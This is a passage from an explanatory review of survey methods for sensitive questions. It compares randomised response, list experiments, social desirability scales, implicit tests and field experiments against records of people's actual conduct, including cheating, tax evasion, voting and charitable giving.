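| Ever failed a class | 30% | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| Average number of arrests | 1.78 | 1.02 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
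| Cheated when marking their own test | 61% | 27% | 55% | 3% |
| Lied about their current location | 23% | 19% | 23% | −26% |

Randomised response did clearly better than direct questioning only in the first two rows, which come from the small 1976 study. It made little difference in the next four rows and did much worse in the last two.

### How an estimate can fall below zero

The last two rows come from *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018), which reports nine experiments. The negative estimate arises, as in the dice games, because some people who should have said yes said no. In the coin version, an estimate of −26% would mean that only 37% of people said yes, although the coin had told about half of them to.

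John and colleagues traced this to innocent people who didn't want to look guilty. Someone who got tails has to say yes to "Did you cheat?" even if she didn't, and worries that the researcher will take it as an admission. The problem disappeared when the conduct was desirable, or when the researchers merely described it as desirable. They also reduced it by changing the procedure slightly to reassure people about how researchers would read their answers.

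The worry is reasonable. Suppose one person in ten cheated. In the coin version, everyone who cheated should say yes, along with half of those who didn't. Of every 100 people, that is 10 who cheated and 45 who didn't, so saying yes raises the probability that a person cheated from 10% to 18%, and saying no lowers it to zero. An innocent person who should say yes because of the coin therefore looks worse if she follows the instructions than if she breaks them.

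In principle the crosswise model avoids this, because neither "same" nor "different" sounds like a confession. But the protection depends partly on respondents not calculating what each answer implies. If one person in ten cheated, someone who answers "different" has about a 36% chance of having cheated, compared with about 2% for someone who answers "same".

### Four estimates of tax evasion

The Dutch study could not detect false confessions, because everyone in it was guilty. Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent (2025), in *Lies in disguise*, compared several methods on a sample that included both guilty and innocent firms. They linked the records of the two authorities that tax businesses in Kampala, Uganda's capital, and then interviewed 3,383 small and medium-sized firms in two surveys. Interviewers first checked that they had the right firm, and usually spoke to the person who knew most about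 its taxes.

According to the figures in Bursztyn and colleagues, 43% of the firms had evaded tax. The direct question gave an estimate of 9%, the Bayesian truth serum 10%, the list experiment 20% and randomised response 30%. A researcher without the records would have concluded fairly confidently that randomised response was the best method, because its 95% confidence interval (24% to 36%) is well above that of the direct question (7% to 11%). None of the intervals includes 43%.

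The records show where the extra admissions came from.

| Method | Estimate | False negative rate | False positive rate | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 9% | 85% | 5% | 60% |
| List experiment | 20% | 75% | 16% | 59% |
| Randomised response | 30% | 65% | 27% | 57% |

Compared with the direct question, randomised response got another 20% of the evaders to admit it, but it also led another 22% of the honest firms to admit it falsely. Because there were more honest firms than evaders, the added false admissions slightly outnumbered the added true ones. Randomised response produced an estimate of 30%, and about half of that came from firms that had paid (0.57 × 0.27, or 15 points). The truth serum classified 58% of firms correctly.

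Those accuracy figures are also worse than they look, for the same reason as in the Norwegian voting surveys. Because 57% of the firms had complied, marking every firm as compliant would have been about as accurate as any of the four methods.

Some of the false positives may be real confessions. The records show whether a firm filed and paid, but a firm that did both could still have understated its income. If indirect questions led owners to admit this, the validation would count their honest answers as errors. But Markhof and colleagues also found direct evidence of confusion. In experiments within the surveys, a slightly more complex task caused many more errors, enough in one case to produce a nonsensical estimate. Asking about compliance instead of non-compliance led people to answer very differently. The results also depended on the interviewer, since some were more diligent than others.

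### When the total is right and the answers are wrong

The same problem appears with voting, where people have much less to lose. Kuhn and Vivyan, in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, used list experiments to ask about non-voting in the 2017 elections in Britain and New Zealand. Because a list experiment doesn't reveal any one person's answer, researchers check it by using official records to sort respondents into voters and non-voters, then calculating a separate list estimate for each group. A perfect method would estimate non-voting at 0% among the voters and 100% among the non-voters.

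In Britain, the list experiment estimated that 8% of voters and 57% of non-voters had not voted, compared with 2% and 73% for the direct question. In New Zealand, the list estimates were 8% and 61%, and the direct estimates were 0% and 71%. The list was less accurate for both groups in both countries, including the non-voters, whose answers it was meant to make more honest.

In Britain, though, 13% of respondents had not voted, and the list's estimate of 14% was closer than the direct question's 10%. Yet about half of the list's "non-voters" had in fact voted. Kuhn and Vivyan's evidence suggests that many people gave a plausible number without really counting.

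Studies that check only totals can miss false admissions. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion measure, both directly and with three indirect methods, and checked the estimates against the actual vote. Randomised response produced higher estimates of the sensitive vote than a direct question or a list experiment. The ballot was secret, so nobody could check individual answers, and false admissions may have cancelled out some of the denials.

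Records of individual conduct are hard to get, and *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) uses an easier check, asking questions to which almost nobody could truthfully answer yes. Its survey of 1,685 members of a German online panel asked whether they had ever received a donated organ and whether they had ever had Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found mainly in Latin America. When asked directly, none of 548 respondents claimed a donated organ and two of 547 claimed Chagas disease. Estimates from the crosswise model were 8% and 5%.

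Nobody has a motive to invent a case of Chagas disease, so these are mistakes. As in the dice games, the formula counts half of all random answers as admissions, so an estimate of 8% would mean about one person in six was answering at random, and an estimate of 5% about one in ten. Schnapp's *Sensitive Question Techniques and Careless Responding* also describes random answers as frequent, and points out that they pull every crosswise estimate towards 50%. The method is therefore least accurate for rare conduct, which is usually what researchers want to measure with it.

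In the same survey, the crosswise model's estimate of excessive drinking was 12 percentage points higher than the direct question's. False positives could account for about half of that difference if people who did not drink excessively answered as carelessly about drinking as people did about organ transplants. The more-is-better assumption would count the whole difference as a success. Höglinger and Diekmann looked for a single cause of the mistakes, such as people speeding through the instructions, but each candidate explained only some of them. Höglinger and Jann later used dice games to test the crosswise model and also found that it produced false positives.

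### How much people hide, according to lists

Blair and colleagues brought together 30 years of list experiments and compared each one with a direct question on the same subject. They found that the gap was typically smaller than 10 percentage points, and close to zero on some subjects. (*Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* corrects ten misstated numbers in the article's text, none of which affects its conclusions.)

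On the face of it, this is reassuring about direct questions, and it is also a practical argument against list experiments in small samples. In the example above, with 1,000 people and a standard error of 5.9 points, a list experiment would be further from the truth, on average, than a direct question with a bias of 5 points, even if everybody answered the list perfectly. The list experiment is more accurate only when the direct question's bias is above about 6 points.

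But the gap between a list and a direct question measures the bias only if people answer the list truthfully. In Uganda that gap was 11 points, while the direct question was 34 points too low. Opposite biases can also offset each other, since people conceal racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others. So Blair and colleagues' result is good evidence that lists seldom change the answer by much, but weaker evidence that people seldom misreport. Many of their comparisons also concern attitudes, which can't be checked against records.

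Researchers can test a list without records by asking about the same conduct in two lists with different harmless statements, which should give the same estimate. According to a World Bank blog post, a paper by Chuang, Dupas and colleagues offers tests of this kind, and its results add to the pessimism about indirect methods. Markhof and colleagues found that such checks didn't reliably catch the errors in Uganda.

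### Why the methods disappoint

Confusion accounts for much of this. Respondents have to follow an unusual procedure correctly, often on a phone or a screen and for little reward. In the Dutch benefit study, interviewers moved 5% to 9% of people in the randomised response groups to the direct question because they couldn't cope with the procedure. These people had little schooling, but the online panel members in Germany also made mistakes.

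Others understand the procedure but don't trust it. Bursztyn and colleagues cite experiments by Coutts and Jann in which at least 79% of respondents said they had fully understood the randomised response instructions, while fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them completely anonymous. Their distrust may be reasonable, since a randomised answer still tells the researcher slightly more about the respondent, though it also looks like a failure to explain the mathematics. People who fear a penalty have the most reason to doubt the method. Van der Heijden and colleagues suspect that randomised response mostly removed the embarrassment of admitting fraud and did less to reduce the fear of repercussions.

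An elaborate privacy device can also put people on their guard, just as too much reassurance can. In the Dutch study, interviewers judged 83% of people in the direct interviews to be free of distrust, compared with 72% of those in the randomised response groups. Randomised response still got more admissions, so the loss of trust didn't outweigh the protection, but it apparently did in some of John and colleagues' experiments.

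None of these methods works on people who are hiding the answer from themselves, since they can decide that the fourth statement on the list doesn't apply to them. A list can't correct a sincere mistake, like those of Carlson and colleagues' participants, who remembered giving more than they had. Some of the Dutch fraudsters may also have been sincerely mistaken. The department classed starting a job and reporting it late as fraud, and someone who had done that might reasonably have thought she had nothing to admit.

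When people are protecting their self-image, asking them about others may work better. In Epley and Dunning's research, students' predictions of how many others would buy a daffodil for charity were much closer to the truth than their predictions about themselves, though still too high. Such questions only work when people know something about the group. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a study in which asking people how their social circle would vote predicted elections better than asking about their own vote, but warn that people are sometimes badly wrong about their peers.

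Vignette experiments are another indirect way to measure attitudes. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people judge mothers more harshly than fathers for putting a career first. Few will say so if she asks, so she describes a parent who leaves two small children at home for a three-month posting abroad, and asks how acceptable the decision is. Half the respondents read about a mother and half about a father. The difference between the two groups' average ratings shows the double standard, though no one has to admit to it and many may not know they have it. The method can't estimate how often people do something, and what people condemn in a story may differ from what they condemn in real life.

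### Gentler ways to ask directly

An alternative to indirect questions is to ask directly but with better wording. In a forgiving preamble, researchers tell respondents that falling short is normal, for example "People vary in how closely they follow public-health recommendations", before asking what they did last week. They can also offer a face-saving answer, such as "I usually vote, but didn't this time".

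Bursztyn and colleagues collect mixed evidence on forgiving wording. Belli and colleagues found that face-saving answers made reports of voting modestly more accurate, and Catania and colleagues found that supportive wording increased reports of taboo sexual behaviour. But Näher and Krumpal found no consistent effect across questions about voting, infidelity, drunk driving and antidepressants. Peter and Valkenburg, who asked about sexual media, found an effect only among people who scored high on a scale of social desirability. In Kaplan and Yu's study, forgiving vignettes made questions seem more sensitive, especially to the interviewers. A preamble can also bias answers in the other direction, because telling people that everyone does something hints at the answer the researcher expects. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest keeping the preamble under 25 words and leaving out moral terms like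 "responsible".

The answer options may matter as much as the preamble. Prelec and his colleagues asked 133 people at a conference of behavioural researchers about 25 questionable practices. Those who could only answer yes or no admitted to 3.8 on average. Those who could choose between "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" and "frequently" admitted to 6.0, and nearly two-thirds of their admissions were "once or twice". Apparently people who have done something once often feel that "no" is closer to the truth than "yes", and the longer scale lets them admit to it without seeing themselves as someone who does that sort of thing.

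Another approach is to let people feel good about themselves first. Research Live's *Survey primes can increase reporting of morally questionable behaviour, finds study* describes two University of Portsmouth experiments on digital piracy, published in 2025. Before asking about illegal downloads, Kate Whitman, Zahra Murad and their colleagues asked some participants about common activities that support the creative industries, such as going to the cinema or paying for a streaming service. These participants were more likely to admit to piracy. The effect was largest among people most concerned with presenting themselves well, and was particularly strong among women.

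The idea comes from research on moral licensing, which suggests that people who have just behaved well feel freer to do something less admirable. It is one of the few remedies aimed at self-image, and it keeps the question simple, so it shouldn't cause the kind of confusion that spoils the crosswise model. But nobody checked the participants' downloads, so treating the extra admissions as honest again relies on the more-is-better assumption. That assumption is fairly safe for a plain question about a minor offence, though someone who has just described her cinema habit might admit to piracy because of one doubtful link that she otherwise wouldn't have counted.

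The bogus pipeline takes the opposite approach and convinces people that lying is pointless. In 1971 the psychologist Harold Sigall, then at the University of Rochester, wanted to know whether white people's prejudice against Black people had declined, as surveys suggested, or whether they had learned to hide it. He attached participants to a fake lie detector. People who thought the machine could read their attitudes tended to reveal more of them, because being contradicted by it would be worse than admitting the truth.

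Höglinger and Jann's dice games support this, because players whose rolls were on a computer mostly told the truth about cheating. But the pipeline requires deceiving people, usually in a laboratory, and it stops working once they have heard of it. There is also no record of a person's prejudice to check answers against, so researchers couldn't tell a participant who had stopped hiding hers from a nervous one who overstated it to be safe.

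## Can a questionnaire identify people who exaggerate?

Researchers can seldom attach respondents to a fake lie detector, but they can add questions to a survey to pick out people who tend to flatter themselves. Psychologists call such a set of questions a social desirability scale, or sometimes a lie scale. Its statements describe virtues that few people have. Suppose there are ten statements, each true of one person in five. If the virtues were unrelated, fewer than one person in 10,000 could truthfully claim eight or more. A researcher who found 50 people in a sample of 1,000 claiming that many would conclude that nearly all of them were exaggerating.

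### Two widely used scales

Crowne and Marlowe's scale, published in 1960, has 33 true-or-false statements. One item in *Original Elements of Marlowe-Crowne Social Desirability Scale* is "I never hesitate to go out of my way to help someone in trouble." Other items describe common failings, such as sometimes feeling resentful at not getting one's way, and people score a point for each one they deny.

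Crowne and Marlowe started with 50 statements and asked staff and graduate students in a psychology department to mark the desirable answer to each. They kept the 47 on which at least 90% of these judges agreed, then narrowed those to the 33 that reliably separated people with high totals from people with low ones. This procedure ensures that people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others, but it doesn't show that those people are exaggerating.

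Paulhus's Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding has 40 items, 20 for impression management and 20 for self-deception. People rate each from 1 (not true) to 7 (very true). Paulhus gives a point only for an extreme answer, so scores on each half range from 0 to 20. Uziel and Schmidt-Barad (2023), in *Impression management in daily life*, give "I never swear" as an example of an impression management item and "My first impressions of people usually turn out to be right" as an example of a self-deception item. People who swear know that they do, so a false answer to the first is probably a lie, while a false answer to the second is more likely to be sincere overconfidence.

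### How researchers use the scores

Some researchers discard all the answers of people who score high on the scale. Others adjust those answers statistically, and the standard scoring of the MMPI, a long personality test, does this automatically, according to Wikipedia's *Social-desirability bias*. Both practices rely on the assumption that people who exaggerate on the scale also exaggerate in the rest of the survey.

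Suppose a survey asks how many hours people volunteered last month, and reported hours rise by 0.1 for every extra point on the Marlowe–Crowne scale. If the average score is 15, a researcher who adjusts for the scale will subtract an hour from the report of someone who scored 25.

Whether she should depends on why reported hours rise with the score. If y is the reported figure, y* the true one and S the scale score, the slope (0.1 in the example) is

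b = [cov(y*, S) + cov(y − y*, S)] / var(S).

Here cov measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and var(S) measures how widely scores vary. The first term in the brackets is how much more high scorers really volunteer, and the second is the exaggeration the researcher wants to remove. The adjustment removes both, so it is right only if the first term is zero.

### People who really are that good

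The usual objection to these scales is that the first term may be large. Wikipedia gives the example of nuns and criminals, who presumably differ in virtue as well as in how they describe themselves. The calculation about ten statements also assumed that virtues are unrelated. But people who never gossip may well be unusually careful about returning what they borrow, so truthful high scores could be far more common than one in 10,000.

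Suppose 150 of 1,000 people get high scores, and 50 of them answered truthfully. A researcher who discards all 150 removes 100 exaggerators along with 50 of the most honest people in the sample, and will probably underestimate how honest people are. Crowne later warned that removing people because they describe themselves favourably only biases the sample.

Psychologists disagree about whether a high score on a social desirability scale reflects style, meaning how a person answers questions, or substance, meaning the person's character. Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, point out that the two views lead to opposite conclusions from the same score. A researcher who holds the style view will distrust a high scorer's other answers, while one who holds the substance view may trust them more.

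Some good evidence suggests that high scores reflect substance. Uziel and Schmidt-Barad cite studies in which people who knew high scorers well described them as trustworthy, and high scorers cheated less on behavioural tests. Lanz and colleagues discuss a 2016 meta-analysis by Connelly and Chang, which compared people's self-descriptions with descriptions by people who knew them. It found that scores on Paulhus's inventory reflect both style and substance, but substance more. However, friends tend to describe each other kindly, so a friend's agreement is weak evidence that a flattering self-description is accurate.

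### Scores and generosity

Lanz and colleagues therefore compared the scores with behaviour. They collected 41 samples, totalling 8,980 people who had filled in a social desirability scale and played an economic game that measured generosity, cooperation or trust. One of the games was the dictator game, in which a player divides money with a stranger.

| Samples | People | Correlation between score and generous or cooperative play |
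|---|---|---|
| All | 8,980 | 0.04 |
| Marlowe–Crowne scale | 2,343 | 0.03 |
| Paulhus's inventory | 3,047 | 0.05 |
| Its impression management half | 2,429 | 0.07 |
| Its self-deception half | 2,429 | 0.03 |
| Games for real money | 5,784 | 0.02 |
| Hypothetical games | 2,620 | 0.07 |

Given the overall correlation, scores account for less than 0.2% of the variation in how people played. Lanz and colleagues expected a positive correlation if the scales measure virtue and a negative one if they measure exaggeration. They found neither, concluded that the scales probably measure a mixture of the two, and advised researchers to stop using them. The difference between real and hypothetical games slightly supports the exaggeration view, because high scorers were slightly more generous than others mainly in the hypothetical games, where generosity cost nothing.

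The meta-analysis is strong evidence that high scorers are not especially generous. It is weaker evidence against the style view, because people who exaggerate may be as generous as anyone else. How much a person exaggerates depends on how inclined she is to do so and how far she falls short of the norm. If the scales measured the amount of exaggeration, high scorers would tend to fall short of the norm and so give less. But if the scales measured only the inclination, scores could be unrelated to giving, since generous and selfish people may be equally inclined to exaggerate.

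A correlation near zero partly answers the usual objection. It suggests that the first term in the slope is small, at least for generosity in games, so adjusting for the score wouldn't remove much real generosity. But adjusting is only worthwhile if the second term is positive, and measuring that term requires both a claim and a record from the same person.

Lanz and colleagues describe a study in which Müller and Moshagen had people play a dictator game both hypothetically and for real money. The higher people scored on impression management, the more their hypothetical generosity exceeded their real generosity, as the style view predicts. But high scorers also cheated less in a separate task, as the substance view predicts. Adjusting for the score would have made high scorers' claims about their generosity more accurate but their claims about their honesty less accurate.

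Lee and Sargeant's study of British donors casts more doubt on the scales, because overstatement was associated with high self-deception scores but not with impression management scores. Researchers who followed Paulhus's advice to correct only for impression management would have ignored the half of the inventory that identified the exaggerators.

### A diary of self-control

Uziel and Schmidt-Barad defend a version of the substance view, arguing that people with high impression management scores care about fitting in and control themselves more when others are present. To test this, they texted 154 students three times a day for ten days. Each time, the students said whether they were alone or with others and rated their self-control at that moment on two statements, such as one about being good at resisting temptation.

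The students sent 4,264 reports. Students with high impression management scores rated their self-control 0.11 points higher on a five-point scale when they were with other people than when they were alone. For students with low scores, the difference was 0.02 points, which could easily be due to chance. Self-deception scores, agreeableness and general self-control didn't show the same pattern. Uziel and Schmidt-Barad conclude that removing high scorers from a study, or adjusting for their scores, is likely to make its measurements worse.

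The difference is small, and the students reported their own self-control. Someone who likes to look good might also say that she controls herself well in company. Uziel and Schmidt-Barad reply that the students answered anonymously and in their own surroundings, and that laboratory studies have found the same pattern in behaviour. Those are reasonable points, but their theory doesn't exclude exaggeration. Someone who adjusts her conduct to whoever is watching may also adjust her answers to suit the questioner, so she could behave better than average in public and still overstate how well she behaves in private.

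### What use remains

The best reason to keep the scales is that people's scores on them are associated with how ethical they claim to be. In a study of American college students published in 1991, the management researchers Donna Randall and Maria Fernandes found that both impression management and self-deception were associated with how ethically students said they behaved. A researcher who ignores this may think she is studying ethics when she is partly studying how people answer questionnaires. But without a record of what the students did, the association could equally mean that high scorers behave better. Randall and Fernandes also found that the perceived desirability of the behaviour influenced students' reports more than either personality measure did. This is ambiguous too, because people may do more of what they think desirable, but it suggests that researchers should consider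 how desirable the behaviour in a question seems before they try to identify people who exaggerate.

Other defenders point to experiments on faking. Lanz and colleagues cite some evidence that the Marlowe–Crowne scale detects faking better than Paulhus's inventory, and other evidence that only Paulhus's inventory detects it. Even if the results were consistent, a high score wouldn't prove that someone was faking, because people who aren't faking might score high too.

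The scales are more useful for comparing situations than for judging people. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns half of her respondents to an interviewer and half to a web form. Both groups should contain about the same number of virtuous people, so if the interviewed group scores higher, the interviewer probably made people embellish. Paulhus compared anonymous and public conditions this way in 1984. A researcher can learn from this comparison which setting to avoid, but not which respondents exaggerated.

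Lanz and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to measure virtue itself use a scale designed for it, such as the Honesty-Humility questionnaire, which has a confirmed link with behaviour on paid tests of dishonesty. The case against using social desirability scales to screen job applicants or prisoners is a little less direct, because the games in the meta-analysis involved small sums. But an employer who rejects high scorers could be rejecting honest applicants, and nobody has shown that the scales can distinguish them from applicants who exaggerate. *Why it is impossible to give the right response*, from Lanz's business school, WHU, suggests that employers also consider things like cultural fit, though applicants can exaggerate that as well.

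### Timing people's reactions

Some psychologists have tried to avoid self-description by using implicit measures, in which they infer attitudes from how quickly people respond. The best known is the implicit association test. In one round, a participant presses the same key for words about herself and words about following rules. In another, words about herself share a key with words about breaking rules. If she is faster in the second round, the researcher infers that she associates herself with rule-breaking.

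Fida, Ghezzi and colleagues (2021), in *The Implicit Component of Moral Disengagement*, developed a different test to measure how readily students excuse cheating. Students see phrases on a screen, such as "Giving hints to help a friend", and must classify these excuses as right in one round and wrong in another, whatever they really think. The faster they are at calling the excuses right, compared with calling them wrong, the more readily they are thought to make excuses for themselves.

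In the main experiment, 118 students in Italy did 15 sums online. The researchers told them that, because of a bug, the solution would appear after six seconds unless they pressed the space bar, and that nobody could know whether they had pressed it. But the computer recorded every press. On average, students failed to press it for about a third of the sums. The table shows how strongly three measures correlated with this record and with students' own reports of cheating during their studies.

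| Measure | Correlation with self-reported cheating | Correlation with recorded cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire on excuses for cheating | 0.67 | −0.06 |
| Implicit association test | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Timed test of excuses | −0.01 | 0.21 |

The questionnaire predicted well what students said about their cheating, but not what they did in the experiment. Self-reported cheating was also unrelated to recorded cheating, though the reports covered years of exams and the experiment recorded only a few minutes of arithmetic. Of the implicit measures, only the timed test of excuses predicted recorded cheating, and with 118 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.38. The record also counts students who forgot to press the space bar as having cheated.

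An earlier experiment by Fida and colleagues is less convincing. They asked 65 psychology students how familiar they were with 35 terms, seven of which were invented, and treated claims to know the invented ones as lies. Both implicit measures predicted these claims in a statistical model that corrected for measurement error. But neither measure had a significant simple correlation with the claims, and the effects disappeared when Fida and colleagues scored the claims in another common way.

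Even if the correlation of 0.21 is accurate, it is far too weak to identify students who cheat. If both measures follow a bell curve, a student in the top half for excuses has about a 57% chance of being in the top half for cheating, compared with 50% for a student picked at random.

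## Do real choices reveal people's morals better than their words?

Questionnaires and reaction times don't predict very well who will cheat, so some researchers give people a real chance to behave badly and watch what they do. The usual argument for trusting these revealed preferences over stated ones is that people have to give up money to make a flattering choice but not to give a flattering survey answer. But people will often pay to look good, so their real choices can mislead too.

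### Money sent by mistake

In September 2013, interviewers asked farmers in eight Tanzanian villages what they would do if 100,000 shillings (about $59) arrived in their mobile phone account by mistake. Fourteen months later, for *Why (field) experiments on unethical behavior are important*, Alem, Eggert and colleagues (2016) sent 225 of these farmers 20,000 shillings (about $12), more than an average household spends in four days. The farmers immediately received a text message from a stranger asking for the money back. They didn't know they were in an experiment, and a stranger would have had little chance of tracing them.

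| Answer in the survey | People | Returned the money |
|---|---|---|
| Would return all of it | 102 | 36% |
| Would return some of it | 49 | 29% |
| Not sure | 20 | 55% |
| Would keep all of it | 54 | 30% |

67% said they would return at least some of the money, and 35% returned any. Bursztyn and colleagues give a figure of 65% for the same study, which matches the share who promised to return everything if the people who answered "some" or "not sure" are left out (102 of 156). Leaving out the unsure removes the most honest group, though it had only 20 people.

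The rows are more informative than the totals. People who promised to return everything were only 7 percentage points more likely to return money than people who said they would keep it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Of the 156 people who gave one of those two answers, 65 broke a promise to return the money and 16 returned money they had said they would keep. If the answers had been unrelated to behaviour, the expected numbers would have been about 67 and 18.

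The comparison has some weaknesses. The survey asked about a sum five times as large as the one the farmers later received, and people may feel less obliged to return a small sum. Alem and colleagues cite a restaurant experiment in which customers who got too much change were less likely to return it when the excess was about $3 than when it was about $12. The farmers also had to make some effort to return the money but could keep it by doing nothing. Alem and colleagues couldn't confirm that 13 of the 225 people had received the message.

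The wording of the message made more difference than what people had said about themselves. After a neutral request, 24% of people returned money. When the sender offered to let them keep 5,000 shillings as thanks, 43% returned the rest, and when he said the money was meant for an orphanage, 37% did. The orphanage message didn't change what the farmers stood to gain, but the return rate was 13 points higher than after the neutral request, a difference that could still be chance. How honest these villagers appeared depended on which message they were sent.

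### Paying to spare someone pain

The Tanzanian farmers answered a survey question and then faced a similar situation more than a year later. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) put different people in real and imagined versions of the same situation at about the same time. In the real version, each of 20 participants had £20 and watched another volunteer appear to receive electric shocks over 20 rounds. The volunteer was working with the researchers, and the shocks on the screen were recordings. Participants could pay £1 to cancel a round's shock, or less to weaken it. They could keep whatever they had left, multiplied at random by up to ten.

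Another 26 people read a short description of the task and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53 of the £20, while the people who faced the real choice kept £12.52. FeldmanHall and colleagues had also asked 88 people to predict the difference, and 74% thought participants would inflict less harm when the shocks were real.

The written version asked participants whether they would spend the £20 to stop the shocks or keep it, while the real version let them keep a little of the money in every round. Everyone in the real version kept something, compared with 7% of those who read the description, and some of that gap probably comes from the difference in format.

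A second experiment helps separate these explanations. FeldmanHall and colleagues wrote a more detailed description, then had other people go through all 20 rounds with imaginary money and shocks. In the most realistic version, participants also met the volunteer and felt a sample shock. People kept more money with each step toward realism, and in the most realistic version they kept about as much as people playing for real money. The groups were small (15 and 20 people), so a difference of £3 could have gone unnoticed, but that is far smaller than the original gap of £11.

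People's words were therefore a poor guide to their conduct mainly because the short description left out so much. Someone who reads one paragraph about shocks and money may think mostly about the rule against hurting people, while someone who decides 20 times with a running total on the screen is constantly reminded of the money. If that is right, researchers could get more accurate predictions by describing the situation in more detail, without making it real.

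Making a situation real can also change which moral distinctions people draw. The best-known hypothetical dilemma in this field, *The Trolley Problem*, is whether someone may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

*The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* describes a milder version, in which people judged whether someone in a small game show should press a button. Their judgments about players and audience members differed when they only imagined the show, and the difference reversed when the researchers staged it. The researchers attribute this to the "hot" emotional state people are in during a real situation, whose effect they can't foresee while they are calm.

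### Do ethicists behave better?

If people fail to live up to their words because they haven't thought hard enough about morality, professional ethicists should do better. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, tested this by surveying professors at universities in five American states. They received replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, a response rate of 58%.

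The professors first rated actions on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good". They then reported their own conduct on eight issues: paying dues to an academic society, voting, keeping in touch with their mothers, eating meat, donating organs and blood, answering students' emails, giving to charity, and answering the survey honestly. For some issues Schwitzgebel and Rust also had evidence of what the professors did, from state voting records, the membership list of the American Philosophical Association, and responses to up to three emails they had sent that looked as though they came from students.

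Each cell in the table gives the figures for ethicists, other philosophers and other professors, in that order.

| Norm | Agreed with it | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Eating mammals is bad | 60 / 45 / 19% | Reported doing so at their last evening meal: 37 / 33 / 45% |
| Giving 10% of income is good | 89 / 85 / 73% | Average share that donors reported giving: 3.7 / 2.6 / 3.6% |
| Not registering as an organ donor is bad | 60 / 56 / 42% | Reported being registered: 68 / 65 / 69% |
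| Giving blood is good | 84 / 80 / 72% | Reported giving recently, if eligible: 13 / 14 / 10% |
| Voting regularly is good | 90 / 85 / 89% | Votes per year in state records: 1.09 / 1.12 / 1.11 |
| Not consistently answering students is bad | 83 / 83 / 85% | Replies to the three emails: 1.9 / 1.8 / 1.9 |
| Losing touch with one's mother is bad | 73 / 74 / 71% | Reported no contact for over 30 days: 10 / 11 / 8% |
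| Paying society dues is good | 66 / 69 / 65% | Reported being a member: 78 / 78 / 87% |
| Answering surveys dishonestly is bad | 89 / 87 / 86% | Admitted doing so in this one: 2 / 4 / 2% |

Ethicists held stricter views than professors outside philosophy on meat, charity, and organ and blood donation, but their conduct was about the same. Schwitzgebel and Rust gave each professor one point for each of seven kinds of good conduct, and the study's three groups averaged 4.4, 4.3 and 4.5.

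A professor who calls giving 10% good but gives 3% hasn't necessarily broken her own rule, because she may not think giving 10% is a duty. But the survey also asked what share of income a typical professor should give. Among those who named a figure above zero, ethicists averaged 5.9% and the other two groups 4.8%. Each group reported giving less than the average it named.

Schwitzgebel and Rust also offered half of the professors a $10 donation to a charity of their choice for completing the survey. The offer raised the response rate from 59% to 67% among philosophers who were not ethicists. Among ethicists, the rate was 59% with or without the offer, though people who care about charity may still ignore a survey.

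### What the professors said and what they did

The accuracy of the professors' answers depended heavily on the topic. Nearly everyone who reported voting in the 2008 presidential election had done so, and the 88 people with complete records since 2000 slightly understated how often they had voted. But among philosophers who were not on the American Philosophical Association's list, 44% of the ethicists and 39% of the others said they were members.

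The gap between what professors claimed and what they did was largest for emails. About half claimed to answer every student email. Of the 122 who made that claim, received all three test emails and had a confirmed address, only 31% answered all three, and on average they answered about 65%. Some professors later explained that they had meant only students whose names they recognised, so they may have misreported less than it seems.

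For conduct that leaves no record, Schwitzgebel and Rust asked a general question that would be easy to fudge, then a specific one that would be harder. They asked how many meals a week included the meat of mammals, and then whether the last evening meal did. Among people who reported one such meal a week, 21% said they had eaten it the previous evening. The figure should have been at most 14%, or about 7% if half of such meals are breakfasts or lunches. This check explains why ethicists can look better on the general question than on the specific one. They were twice as likely as professors outside philosophy to say they ate no mammals (27% against 13%), but the groups differed much less in what they reported eating at their last evening meal.

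The email results also show that people's stated morals can be related to what they say they do without being related to what they actually do. Professors who thought it worse to neglect students' emails claimed higher reply rates, and this link was strongest among ethicists (a correlation of 0.38). But professors who called such neglect bad answered 63% of the test emails, compared with 61% for the rest. A researcher with only the questionnaire would have concluded that the professors acted on their stated views.

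People's moral views can match their conduct because the views shape the conduct or because the conduct shapes the views. Ethicists voted no more often than other professors, but the ethicists who thought voting important did vote more (a correlation of 0.36, against 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for professors in other fields). Schwitzgebel and Rust suggest that the simplest explanation is rationalisation, in which ethicists vote as often as they would have anyway and then adopt a view that fits. For charity, however, the link was weakest among ethicists, and across all the issues the three groups were about equally consistent.

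Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude that ethicists probably don't behave better than other professors. Their study is good evidence about how American academics carry out everyday duties, but much of it relies on self-reports, and it can't show how ethicists would have behaved if they had never studied ethics. Perhaps people who find it hard to be good are drawn to the subject, and studying it brings them up to the average.

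### Giving for an audience

The professors could have answered the test emails to impress the researchers only if they had guessed where the emails came from. In most experiments, though, people know that someone will see what they choose. *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2024) shows that the effect of an audience depends on how researchers present the choice.

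Researchers commonly use one of two methods to study real choices. With a single choice, a person might take €100 or give it up to save a life. With a price list, she answers the same question for many sums, say every €10 from €0 to €200. A computer then picks one sum at random and carries out her answer for that sum. If she cares only about the money and the life, her answer at €100 should be the same under both methods.

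In the model, she also cares about how generous she seems, to others or to herself. In a single choice she gives if

V − c + µ(R₁ − R₀) > 0.

Here V is what saving the life is worth to her in euros, and c is the money she gives up. R₁ is how generous she will seem if she gives, R₀ is how generous she will seem if she doesn't, and µ is how much she cares about seeming generous. If µ is zero, she gives whenever V is greater than c, so her choice reveals V. Otherwise she may give even when c is greater than V.

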